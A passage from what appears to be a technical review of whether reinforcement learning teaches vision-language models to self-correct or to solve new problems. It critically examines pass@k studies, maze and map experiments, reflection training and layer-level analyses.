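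A third exercise taught the model to use a failed attempt at locating a button or other element on a screen. When the model was wrong, the researchers told it so and let it try again. The table compares three tries with this feedback to three independent tries on a test called ScreenSpot.

| Model | One try | Three tries, told of each failure | At least one of three independent tries right |
|---|---|---|---|
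| InternVL3-8B, no screen training | 71.6% | 75.1% | 77.9% |
| Ordinary screen training | 83.6% | 84.8% | 87.2% |
| Screen training with reflection exercises | 85.1% | 89.6% | 87.4% |

Without the exercises, the models did better when they didn't know about their earlier failures, perhaps because they tended to repeat them, as the untrained Qwen models did. With the exercises, they did better when they knew about those failures. The exercises hardly changed the result for independent tries (87.2% to 87.4%), so they seem to have taught the model to use its failures, not just to locate elements better.

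The researchers then created examples of recovery by altering successful recordings. They either changed the goal so that a correct action became a plausible mistake, or inserted an action that did nothing. In the last stage, the model attempted tasks on simulated phones, and other software found the model's first wrong step and wrote the correct action and a way to recover. The model then learned to imitate these corrections.

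On the harder simulated tasks, the success rate was 14.6% without the recovery examples, 23.6% with the altered recordings, and 34.7% when the last stage was added. Part of the final gain may have come from showing the model the right action at the step where it went wrong, which is ordinary instruction and requires no reflection. On AndroidWorld, a separate test, the final model succeeded 34.5% of the time, compared with 33.0% for UI-TARS-7B, a model of similar size.

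The last stage used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues compared the two by applying the same kind of tuning to their pointing task, starting both methods from the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The model scored 55.6% on the out-of-distribution tests after supervised fine-tuning and 73.2% after GRPO with returned pictures. In this comparison, imitating corrections transferred less well to new material than reinforcement learning did.

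### Leading systems on an interactive test

None of these training experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. The closest test of those models is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Each game uses a grid of up to 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting and seeing what changes. Some games include an undo action.

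The score depends on efficiency as well as success. Each level's score is the ratio of the human baseline's number of actions to the model's, squared, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. In March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score among leading models, at 0.5%.

Scores then rose quickly. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3% on the standard setup (ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026) and 100% on the adapted one (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

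The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), these changes tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing its weights.

A high score doesn't require vision either. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the games supply each frame as a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 15, which a developer can give to a model as text or turn into a picture. ARC Prize says the winner of an early round of the ARC-AGI-3 competition used both. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, gave Anthropic's Opus 5 the grid as text, with no screenshots, and it scored 99.95%.

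The ARC-AGI-3 results therefore show that leading systems can learn from the visible consequences of their actions, but they don't isolate self-correction. The first moves in a game without instructions are as much experiments as errors, and a player that seldom made mistakes would score well without correcting any. The results also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, which would require testing the same model before and after that training with the same setup.

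## Repeated-sampling tests of whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Most of the training experiments described so far measured accuracy with one response per question, so they can't show whether a model gained new abilities or only became more reliable. Pass@k, which gives each model many attempts at every problem, can help separate the two.

### How pass@k works

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, this chance rises to 92% with 256 attempts.

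Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from n sampled answers, of which c are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers that are all wrong. Suppose a model reads a point on a chart correctly in two of eight attempts. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four attempts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only wrong readings, so pass@4 is 1 − 15 ÷ 70 = 79%. The simpler formula would give 68% for the observed success rate of 25%, because it underestimates pass@k on average when p is an estimate.

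Pass@k with a small k measures how useful a model is in practice. A large k also captures rare successes, so researchers use it to probe the reasoning boundary, the set of problems a model can solve within a stated number of attempts. The number must be stated because a model with unlimited attempts would solve nearly everything. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as k grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of problems with a nonzero chance of success, and a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability.

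Changing k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, can reverse which of two models scores higher. Suppose model A has a 5% chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance on another 20, while model B has a 50% chance on each of 60 of the same problems and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, A scores 4% and B scores 30%. With 256 attempts, A scores 80% and B scores 60%.

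Pass@k is also the accuracy that a perfect judge would reach by picking one of k answers. If training lowers a model's pass@k, it lowers the highest accuracy the model could reach by choosing among k of its own answers.

Guessing makes the measure unreliable when a question has few possible answers. With four options, a model that picks at random has a 99.99% chance (1 − 0.75^32) of being right at least once in 32 attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 because larger values reward repeated guessing, but even 32 is far too many for four-option questions. Researchers can reduce the problem by leaving out multiple-choice questions, using programming tasks that a lucky guess can't pass, or reading the reasoning behind the right answers.

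### The case that reinforcement learning adds nothing new

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts per problem.

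The researchers also followed one text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, through a long GRPO run. The table gives its scores on new problems from Omni-MATH, the competition collection it trained on, and on MATH500, a separate, easier test.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
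| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. So the early part of the run made the model more reliable, and most of the narrowing in the range of problems it could solve came later.

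Average scores don't show which problems each model solved, so Yue and colleagues listed them for two tests. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a block of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them itself, but Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

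Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, which hurts its performance when it gets many attempts at a problem. The researchers raised the randomness of the trained model's sampling until its output was as varied as the base model's. This narrowed the gap between the two models at large k (the number of attempts) but didn't close it.

Other papers report similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely next token) before reinforcement learning but got right afterwards. With random sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. On a 30-problem test such as AIME, that drop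 would be a single problem, from 20 solved to 19.

#### The experiment with pictures

For the visual experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. They compared it with the original model on MathVista and MathVision after removing the multiple-choice questions. As in the text experiments, the trained model was ahead at small k and the original model was ahead at large k.

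A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to some of the hardest problems, those with an average accuracy below 5%. For both the original and the trained model, seven of the eight problems had at least one solution with correct reasoning. The sample is small, but the original model's correct answers were clearly not all due to luck.

The image encoder produces the same vectors on every attempt, so if a model reads a diagram correctly and reasons soundly from it in one attempt out of a hundred, the vectors must have contained the detail it missed in the other 99. Training can therefore improve the model's accuracy by making the correct reading more common, even if the encoder preserves no more detail than before.

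The experiment covers one model, one training set and two mathematics tests. The model had also been instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't reflect pretraining alone.

#### The contrast with distillation

Yue and colleagues compared the text-only Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a distilled version, trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The distilled version did clearly better than the base model at every k they tested, whereas a version trained with reinforcement learning alone lost its lead as k grew.

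This makes sense if the limit comes from the source of the training text. Ordinary RLVR reinforces only solutions that the model wrote, whereas a teacher can supply solutions that the student would almost never write. The researchers did not run this comparison on visual tasks, where a teacher's text could help much less if the student can't see what the text describes.

### Mazes that the base model never solved

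Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, objected that tests in mathematics and programming favour the base model because pretraining covers those subjects heavily. They chose finding a path through a picture of a maze, a task they expected pretraining to cover poorly. In their framework, Ariadne, the model sees a green starting square, a red goal and black walls, and writes a list of moves (up, down, left or right). The answer counts as correct only if it matches the known path exactly.

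Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained with GRPO on 4,700 mazes with paths of one to five steps and at most two turns, then tested on new mazes with paths of up to ten steps. The last column of the table, added for comparison, gives the calculated score of a program that knows the path length and picks every move at random.

| Steps in path | Base model, pass@1 | Trained model, pass@1 | Base model, pass@1024 | Trained model, pass@1024 | Random moves, pass@1024 |
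|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3% | 74.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 61.1% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 27.9% | 32% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 29.9% | 17% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0% | 100% | 63% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0% | 41% | 22% |
| 7 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0% | 14% | 6% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

On five-step mazes, the base model scored 0% at pass@1024 and the trained model scored 100%. The trained model also solved 41% of six-step mazes and 14% of seven-step mazes, although it had never trained on paths that long. On mazes of eight or more steps, both models scored 0%. Shen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning created an ability that the base model lacked.

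#### What a score of zero means

The comparison with random moves complicates that conclusion. There are 4^5 = 1,024 possible sequences of five moves, so the random program finds the right one within 1,024 attempts 63% of the time, while the base model never found it. The base model was right 26.3% of the time on one-step mazes, compared with 25% for random choice, and 1.1% of the time on two-step mazes, compared with 6.3% for random choice.

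A model can do this much worse than chance only if something consistently pushes it away from the right answer. For example, it might write paths of the wrong length or keep repeating a few sequences. Training may have had to correct such a habit before any skill at reading mazes could show, and pass@k can't separate the effect of that correction from the skill itself.

The trained model's single-attempt scores are better evidence of a real skill than its pass@1024 scores. In single attempts, it scores 7.6% on five-step mazes, almost 80 times what random moves would score, and 0.5% on six-step mazes, about 20 times the random score. Its pass@1024 scores on the longer mazes are less impressive because the random program scores 22% and 6% on them.

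The scores for 1,024 attempts may also be extrapolated from fewer attempts. In the paper's five cases where a model solved some but not all mazes of a given length, the score at 64 attempts was always between 53% and 60% of the score at 1,024, even though the cases involve two models and five lengths. Real samples would produce such a steady ratio only by coincidence. It would be expected if the researchers had made about 128 attempts per maze, found one or two successes on most of the mazes a model could solve, and used the simpler formula to calculate the scores for larger values of k. The base model's score of zero would then be based on about 128 attempts per maze, which is still enough to show that it hardly ever succeeded.

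#### A reward that gives away part of the path

With a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Shen and colleagues avoided this by giving a wrong answer 0.1 for each move that matched the known path before the first mistake. A complete match got 0.2 per move. They also multiplied the reward by a factor that grew with the number of turns.

Suppose the correct path is "right, right, down, down, down". If we ignore the factor for turns, an attempt that begins "right, up" earns 0.1, one that begins "right, right, down, left" earns 0.3, and the full path earns 1.0. Even when all eight attempts in a group fail, the model can therefore still learn which one got furthest.

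This reward gives the model much more information than a right-or-wrong verdict. Someone who learned only whether each guess was right might have to try all 1,024 sequences of five moves, but knowing how many of the first moves were right would let them work out the path one move at a time, in at most 16 guesses. The reward draws on a known solution in a way that an ordinary check of the final answer doesn't, though this isn't distillation, because no stronger model wrote any examples.

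Ariadne therefore refutes the broad claim that reinforcement learning can never teach a model to solve problems that its base model can't solve within a large number of attempts. Right-or-wrong rewards might have been enough to do this, since the base model solved every one-step maze within 1,024 attempts and could have progressed from those to longer ones. A second run on the same mazes with a right-or-wrong reward would show whether they are enough.

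The choice of training mazes probably helped too. According to the published formula, about 38% of them had one step, 38% had five, and none had three. The trained model still solved 28% of three-step mazes on the first attempt, so its learning extended beyond the lengths it practised. But the most striking result came from five-step mazes, which were among the most common in training.

#### From mazes to maps

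Shen and colleagues then tested the model on two sets of real maps without further training. MapBench tests route-finding through places such as zoos, campuses and shopping centres, and scores each route against the shortest one, so 1.0 is ideal and higher is worse. ReasonMap tests route-finding on public transport maps. As a control, the researchers trained a copy of the model on the same mazes with supervised fine-tuning.

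| Test | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning on mazes | Reinforcement learning on mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapBench, average over nine kinds of map | 1.74 | 1.69 | 1.44 |
| ReasonMap, short questions | 13.3% | 15.4% | 14.5% |
| ReasonMap, long questions | 6.0% | 4.1% | 7.5% |

Reinforcement learning on mazes improved routes on all nine kinds of map, most on hiking trails (from 2.29 to 1.47) and least on city maps (from 1.93 to 1.91). Fine-tuning on the same mazes helped much less and made the model worse on ReasonMap's long questions. Three other Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters also improved on both tests after reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues found a similar advantage over imitation when training models to point at items in tables and charts.

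The gains on ReasonMap are small, and on its short questions fine-tuning did slightly better. The scores are also averages over single attempts, so they can't show whether the model found routes its base model never would have. It may only have become more reliable at planning the kind of route it could already plan.

### Gains and losses in the same training run

Pass@k for a whole test combines gains and losses. If training makes ten problems solvable and twenty others unsolvable, pass@k falls despite the ten gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted gains and losses separately in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained the text-only Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics for 20 passes through the data and tested it on 976 problems from three other collections, with 256 attempts at each problem.

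The base model had failed 265 of these problems in all 256 attempts. After training, the model solved 38 of them. But it failed 152 of the 711 problems the base model had solved at least once, four times as many as it newly solved.

Some of these changes are luck, because a model with a tiny chance of solving a problem may get one right answer in 256 attempts and none in the next 256. If a problem's difficulty hasn't changed, a single right answer is as likely to come before training as after it, and five right answers would all come after training only 3% of the time. Of the 38 gained problems, 21 had only one right answer after training, and three had five or more. Among 976 problems, a few cases like those three are likely to occur by chance.

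The losses are more certain. There were 152 losses and 38 gains, whereas luck alone would produce about as many of each, and the base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. The paper predicts the same risk in vision-language models that read charts or plan in space, but it tests only mathematics in text.

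#### Why training loses problems

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of rare solutions to updates on problems that the model can already solve. During training, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's success rate on that problem is roughly 1 in 8, and its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 100%. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which makes the model lose rare solutions to other problems.

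By the end of the run, the model solved 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16% at the start. On two of the harder tests, the last 15 training passes raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. The long run by Yue and colleagues followed the same pattern.

To test their explanation, Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, penalizing each wrong answer. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the two harder tests. Training only on problems the model already solved tended to lower pass@256, with larger drops for problems it solved more often. This is stronger evidence than the 38 gained problems, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the result changed with it.

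It still doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems it previously couldn't. If the model has a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, eight attempts will all fail 87% of the time. Many of the training problems with no successes were therefore ones the model could already solve occasionally.

The researchers' final method gives the most weight to problems the model rarely solves and drops those it solves in at least half of its attempts. On AIME 2025 it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On the other three tests pass@256 rose by at most 0.4 points, but ordinary policy-gradient training lowered it by 9.8 points on one of them and 8.5 on another, so the method mostly prevented losses.

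Model size may also matter. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter language model directly after pretraining. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. The paper calls the early rise an expansion of the reasoning boundary, but also attributes it to abilities that lay dormant after pretraining, which is close to the sceptics' view.

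### Sixty worked solutions

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added a little outside help where ordinary training gets no signal. They repeated the same procedure three times on five text-only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. First they sampled 256 answers to every training problem to measure its difficulty for that model. Then they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems. The model had solved half of these only after about 32 attempts, and the other half were slightly too hard for it to solve. Finally they ran ordinary GRPO on a range of problems suited to the model's new level.

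The new training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models across five models and three mathematics tests, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The base models had left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and the new training solved 226 of them. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved. They gained about six problems for each one lost, compared with one gained for every four lost in Chen and colleagues' run.

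Each model received only sixty worked solutions from the teacher, and the training problems were separate from the test problems, so the models can't have copied the answers. But the teacher was still a source of new solutions, as in distillation. The comparison with plain reinforcement learning changes the teacher, the choice of problems and the order of training at once. A version with the same choice of problems and no teacher would show how much a model can do with rewards alone.

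Some of the starting scores also look implausibly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, got 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 64.5% in Chen and colleagues' tests. Something in the setup, such as a short limit on answer length, may have lowered the newer model's score, and training could have raised pass@256 partly by teaching models to work within the setup. In one case with a doubtful starting score, plain reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did (33.3%).

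These studies make the results of Yue and colleagues and Shen and colleagues easier to reconcile. Yue and colleagues gave right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics problems, about two-thirds of which the base model could already solve within 256 attempts. Such a model can lose many rare solutions during training and gets little signal from the problems it can't solve. In the maze experiment, the base model had almost no solutions to lose beyond the shortest paths, and the reward gave a signal even when every attempt failed. Whether reinforcement learning extends the range of problems a model can solve seems to depend more on these conditions than on any fixed property of the method.

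### Octopus and the multiple-choice problem

Ariadne trained models to find paths, but the pass@k result closest to self-correction in vision-language models comes from Octopus, the method that builds examples of correction by recombining a model's own attempts. Ding and colleagues found that Octopus beat GSPO, the ordinary reinforcement learning method it builds on, by 2.5 points at k = 1 and 4.6 points at k = 32 on MMStar's image questions. They also report a lead over the base model, and conclude that learning to self-correct substantially extended the model's reasoning boundary.

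MMStar can't support that conclusion because it consists of 1,500 multiple-choice questions, as *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) notes. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) took the questions from existing benchmarks and removed those that several language models could answer without the picture, but a model can still guess the answers to the rest. Random choice scores 22% to 24% on four of the source benchmarks, which is about what four options would give.

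At k = 32, a program that guessed at random would score almost 100%. GSPO scored at least 4.6 points less than Octopus, so it scored at most 95.4%, which is worse than random guessing. This is presumably because it kept choosing the same wrong option on some questions. A 4.6-point lead is about 69 questions on which Octopus picked the right option at least once and GSPO never did.

Either better reasoning or more varied answers could explain that result. If a model picks the right option 2% of the time, it has a 48% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. If its answers vary a little more and it picks that option 10% of the time, its chance is 97%. Ding and colleagues attribute their result to Octopus keeping its output more varied during training.

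Varied guessing can't explain the lead at k = 1, because it doesn't raise single-attempt accuracy. That lead shows that Octopus was more accurate than GSPO on MMStar, but not that it could solve problems GSPO couldn't. To test whether it could, the researchers could remove the answer options and read the reasoning on the hardest questions, as Yue and colleagues did for their visual experiment.

### Solving more problems is not correcting errors

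In a pass@k test, the model attempts each question up to k times without seeing its earlier answers, so it has nothing to correct. The researchers use an answer key to find the successes. A model could therefore solve every maze within 1,024 attempts and still fail to notice when a path runs through a wall. A model could also learn to correct its mistakes on problems it already solved occasionally, and its pass@k at large k would not change.

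Pass@k is indirectly relevant to self-correction. A model that can't produce the right answer in hundreds of attempts is unlikely to produce it on review, unless its first answer gives it a useful start, or a tool or new picture adds information. If reinforcement learning increases the number of problems a model can solve, it also increases the number of errors that a review could correct. None of these experiments measured whether the model detects those errors.

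Researchers could adapt repeated sampling to measure self-correction. They would collect wrong answers to questions about pictures, without multiple-choice options, and have the model review each one 256 times before and after reinforcement learning. Both versions would need to review the same wrong answers, because a trained model's own remaining errors may be harder to spot. If the trained model corrected errors that the base model never corrected in 256 reviews, and changed no more right answers to wrong ones than the base model did, reinforcement learning would have extended the model's ability to correct itself.

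## Studies of how the image is used and what reinforcement learning changes inside

Repeated sampling shows how many problems a model can solve but not why it fails the others. Suppose a model gives the wrong difference between two points on a chart. The limit is perception if the image encoder blurred the values or the language model misread them, and reasoning if the model read both values correctly but subtracted them wrongly.

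When a model corrects itself, it can fix a subtraction error from its own text, but it has to return to the image vectors to fix a misreading of the image.

### Reflection on the picture and on the argument

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 ordinary models and 8 reasoning models on 12 kinds of image task. Writing out the reasoning before answering raised average performance by 6.1% in mathematics and 2.9% in science, but lowered it by 4.8% in counting objects and 4.6% in locating a described object. Open reasoning models performed only slightly better than the models they were trained from. The researchers attribute this small gain to training that concentrated on mathematics.

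To find the difficult steps, they had OpenAI's o4-mini break problems into smaller questions. Answering a visual probe requires the picture, for example to judge whether two triangles in a diagram are similar. A textual probe covers only the working that follows, such as solving the resulting equation. Performance on visual probes was 20% lower than on textual ones and correlated more strongly with success on the full problems.

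Visual probes test reasoning as well as perception, however, so the gap doesn't measure perception alone. The researchers also sorted the models' failures by hand. In logic puzzles, more than 80% were "visual reasoning errors", which they define as perceiving the picture correctly but drawing the wrong conclusion from it, so a better image encoder would not fix them.

Jin and colleagues then split each response into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 label verbal and visual reflection in each. In verbal reflection, the model questions its argument ("Wait, my earlier assumption might be wrong"), while in visual reflection it questions its reading of the picture ("Let me double-check the image"). In reasoning models such as QVQ-72B-Preview, verbal reflection peaked about halfway through the response, while visual reflection declined steadily.

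The labelling instructions weaken this result. Under them, GPT-4.1 had to count plain description as visual reflection, with "There seems to be a red circle next to the box" as an example. Models usually describe a picture before they reason about it, so the count could fall over the course of a response even if expressions of doubt about what the picture shows were equally frequent throughout.

A second test gives better evidence that visual reflection is shallow. When the researchers hid crucial parts of the pictures behind a mosaic, the models reflected more but still rarely declined to answer. In one example, however, OpenAI's o3 zoomed in on the hidden region, found no detail there and declined.

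The researchers also measured attention, which determines how much each new token draws on earlier ones, using weights that add up to 1. In Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, attention shifted from the image to the model's own reasoning as the response grew. Some of that shift is expected simply because the text gets longer. If a model spread its attention evenly, a picture with 1,369 vectors would get 82% of it after 300 tokens of text and 31% after 3,000. A falling share doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the picture, although if it had, that would help explain why removing the picture made so little average difference to the judges in *Aha Moment Revisited*.

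### Training a model to look again

Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect to Inform*, call this tendency "visual drift" and propose a remedy, Visual Re-Examination (VRE). In one example, the trained model counts one person in a small oil painting on a wall. When it reflects on its answer, it detects that the figure is holding a child and changes the count to two. The image vectors must therefore have contained some information about the child from the start.

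The method has three stages, all applied to Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

1. The model answers each question eight times, and the researchers drop questions it never gets right. For the rest, they return the model's account of the picture to it and prompt it to look again. They fine-tune it on about 80,000 of the resulting responses, all with right final answers.
2. GRPO on about 60,000 questions rewards right answers and useful reflections.
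3. The model learns from about 12,000 of its own successful responses, including some to questions it had previously failed.

| Training | V\*-Bench (small details) | MathVista | MathVerse | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 68.2 | 49.2 | 83.7 |
| Fine-tuning on reflections | 80.1 | 69.2 | 49.6 | 87.8 |
| The same, then GRPO | 83.8 | 71.0 | 52.5 | 88.7 |
| All three stages | 84.3 | 71.2 | 53.1 | 88.8 |

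Fine-tuning produced most of the gain on charts, and GRPO produced most of the gain on MathVerse. The researchers did not run GRPO on the same questions without reflections, so training on the questions alone could explain much of the improvement. About a third of the GRPO questions also came from the creators of V\*-Bench.

A more basic weakness of the reflection reward is that its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, is a text-only model. It can assess whether a reflection reads like a second look at the picture, but not whether the new detail is real. Lv and colleagues also show that VRE's reflections are harder to predict from the preceding text than those of a rival method. They treat this as a sign of new visual information, but an invented detail would also be hard to predict.

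Rewarding the answer can also hide bad reasoning. In a geometry example, the model after GRPO assigns a right-angled triangle two sides of 5 and a longest side of 10, which is impossible. Its reflection confirms the right angle but does not detect the contradiction, and it still picks the correct option. After the third stage, the model detects the contradiction.

Accuracy peaked after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning and collapsed after 150. The final model solved, at least once, 68.1% of the questions that the fine-tuned model had failed in every attempt. The researchers call this a "boundary breakthrough", but it is weak evidence about the reasoning boundary because these were training questions and the number of attempts was small.

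Attention plots suggest that the trained model used the image again during its reflection. In the untrained model, attention to the image faded as the text grew longer, but in the trained model it rose again during the reflection.

### Taking models apart by layer

In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) examined three published training recipes, OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1, to find out what reinforcement learning changes inside a model. All three start from a Qwen model and apply supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. Checkpoints from each stage are public, so the researchers could separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the earlier fine-tuning.

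They first tested which of the 28 layers in the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B matter for vision and which matter for reasoning. To test vision, they took pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as the number of objects, and swapped the image vectors at a single layer. If the answer changed, the later layers were still taking that information from the image vectors. Recognising objects depended mainly on the early layers, while counting and reading text also involved the middle ones. To test reasoning, they skipped one layer at a time while the model worked on text-only mathematics. Skipping late layers hurt performance most.

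The researchers next compared how fine-tuning and reinforcement learning changed the model's weights. Both changed the middle layers most. The researchers then split each layer's change into independent directions and ranked them by size. In the middle and late layers, reinforcement learning concentrated its changes in fewer directions than fine-tuning did. Attention from the reasoning text to the image also rose in those layers under all three training recipes. These measurements of where training changed the model don't show what it gained.

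#### What transplanted layers can do

To connect the changes to abilities, Li and colleagues copied blocks of layers from each model after reinforcement learning into the same model before it. They scored the hybrids on three tests:

- **Vision:** the share of questions the model answers correctly with the picture but not with a black image.
- **Vision to reasoning:** the share it answers correctly both with the picture and with a written description in its place.
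- **Reasoning:** accuracy on text-only mathematics.

| Recipe and test | Before RL | With RL's middle and late layers | With RL's early and middle layers | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner, vision | 47 | 42 | 45 | 42 |
| OpenMMReasoner, vision to reasoning | 55 | 59 | 63 | 61 |
| OpenMMReasoner, reasoning | 78 | 81 | 78 | 78 |
| MMR1, vision | 44 | 37 | 45 | 50 |
| MMR1, vision to reasoning | 46 | 51 | 50 | 54 |
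| MMR1, reasoning | 60 | 61 | 64 | 62 |
| ReVisual-R1, vision | 40 | 42 | 41 | 35 |
| ReVisual-R1, vision to reasoning | 56 | 59 | 58 | 59 |
| ReVisual-R1, reasoning | 81 | 85 | 84 | 88 |

Reinforcement learning raised the vision-to-reasoning score under all three recipes, but the vision score rose under only one and fell under the other two. Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't uniformly improve perception and that its consistent contribution is in the middle and late layers. Copying those layers improved both the vision-to-reasoning and reasoning scores in all three cases.

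But the early and middle layers did almost as well. Copying only the early layers of MMR1 raised its reasoning score from 60 to 79, far above the fully trained model's 62. This odd result may be partly noise. Every score is a whole number, so each test probably had about 100 questions, and a score of 60 on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points.

The vision score can also fall without any loss of perception. Suppose a model answers 60 questions correctly with the picture and would get 20 of those right without it, so its score is 40. If training makes it better at guessing, it might answer 64 correctly with the picture and be able to get 28 of those right without it. Its score would then fall to 36 even though it answers more questions correctly.

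Merging can show that a block of layers is enough to carry an improvement into another model, but not that the improvement needed those layers. To test whether it did, Li and colleagues repeated OpenMMReasoner's reinforcement learning with one block of layers frozen at a time. With the late layers frozen, the reasoning score rose from 26 to 34, the same as in the ordinary run, and the vision-to-reasoning score rose from 21 to 27, compared with 29 in the ordinary run. These figures contradict their statement that freezing the late layers eliminates the gains. The model could evidently make most of the same gains by changing other layers.

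### What a probe can find

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, looked for changes in what a model's internal vectors contain. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO to act in four environments: crossing a grid while avoiding holes (FrozenLake), pushing boxes onto targets (Sokoban), combining two cards to make 12 (EzPoints) and searching a simulated room for an object (Navigation). Success rose from 16% to 78% in FrozenLake, from 13% to 80% in Sokoban and from 2% to 81% in EzPoints.

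The rewards depended only on actions, yet the model also improved by up to 11 points on questions about the pictures, such as counting holes or boxes and naming a card or object. Supervised fine-tuning on 2,400 expert runs per environment brought no improvement.

To locate the change, the researchers trained probes, which here are small networks that learn to predict a fact, such as the number of holes, from the model's internal vectors. Jin and colleagues used a different kind of probe. The table gives the probes' accuracy on new pictures at the encoder's output and at two of the language model's 36 layers.

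| Environment | Image encoder, range during training | Middle layer, before → after | Last layer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 65.6–68.9% | 80.6% → 91.7% | 80.6% → 85.6% |
| Sokoban | 20.7–23.6% | 47.9% → 63.6% | 46.4% → 60.7% |

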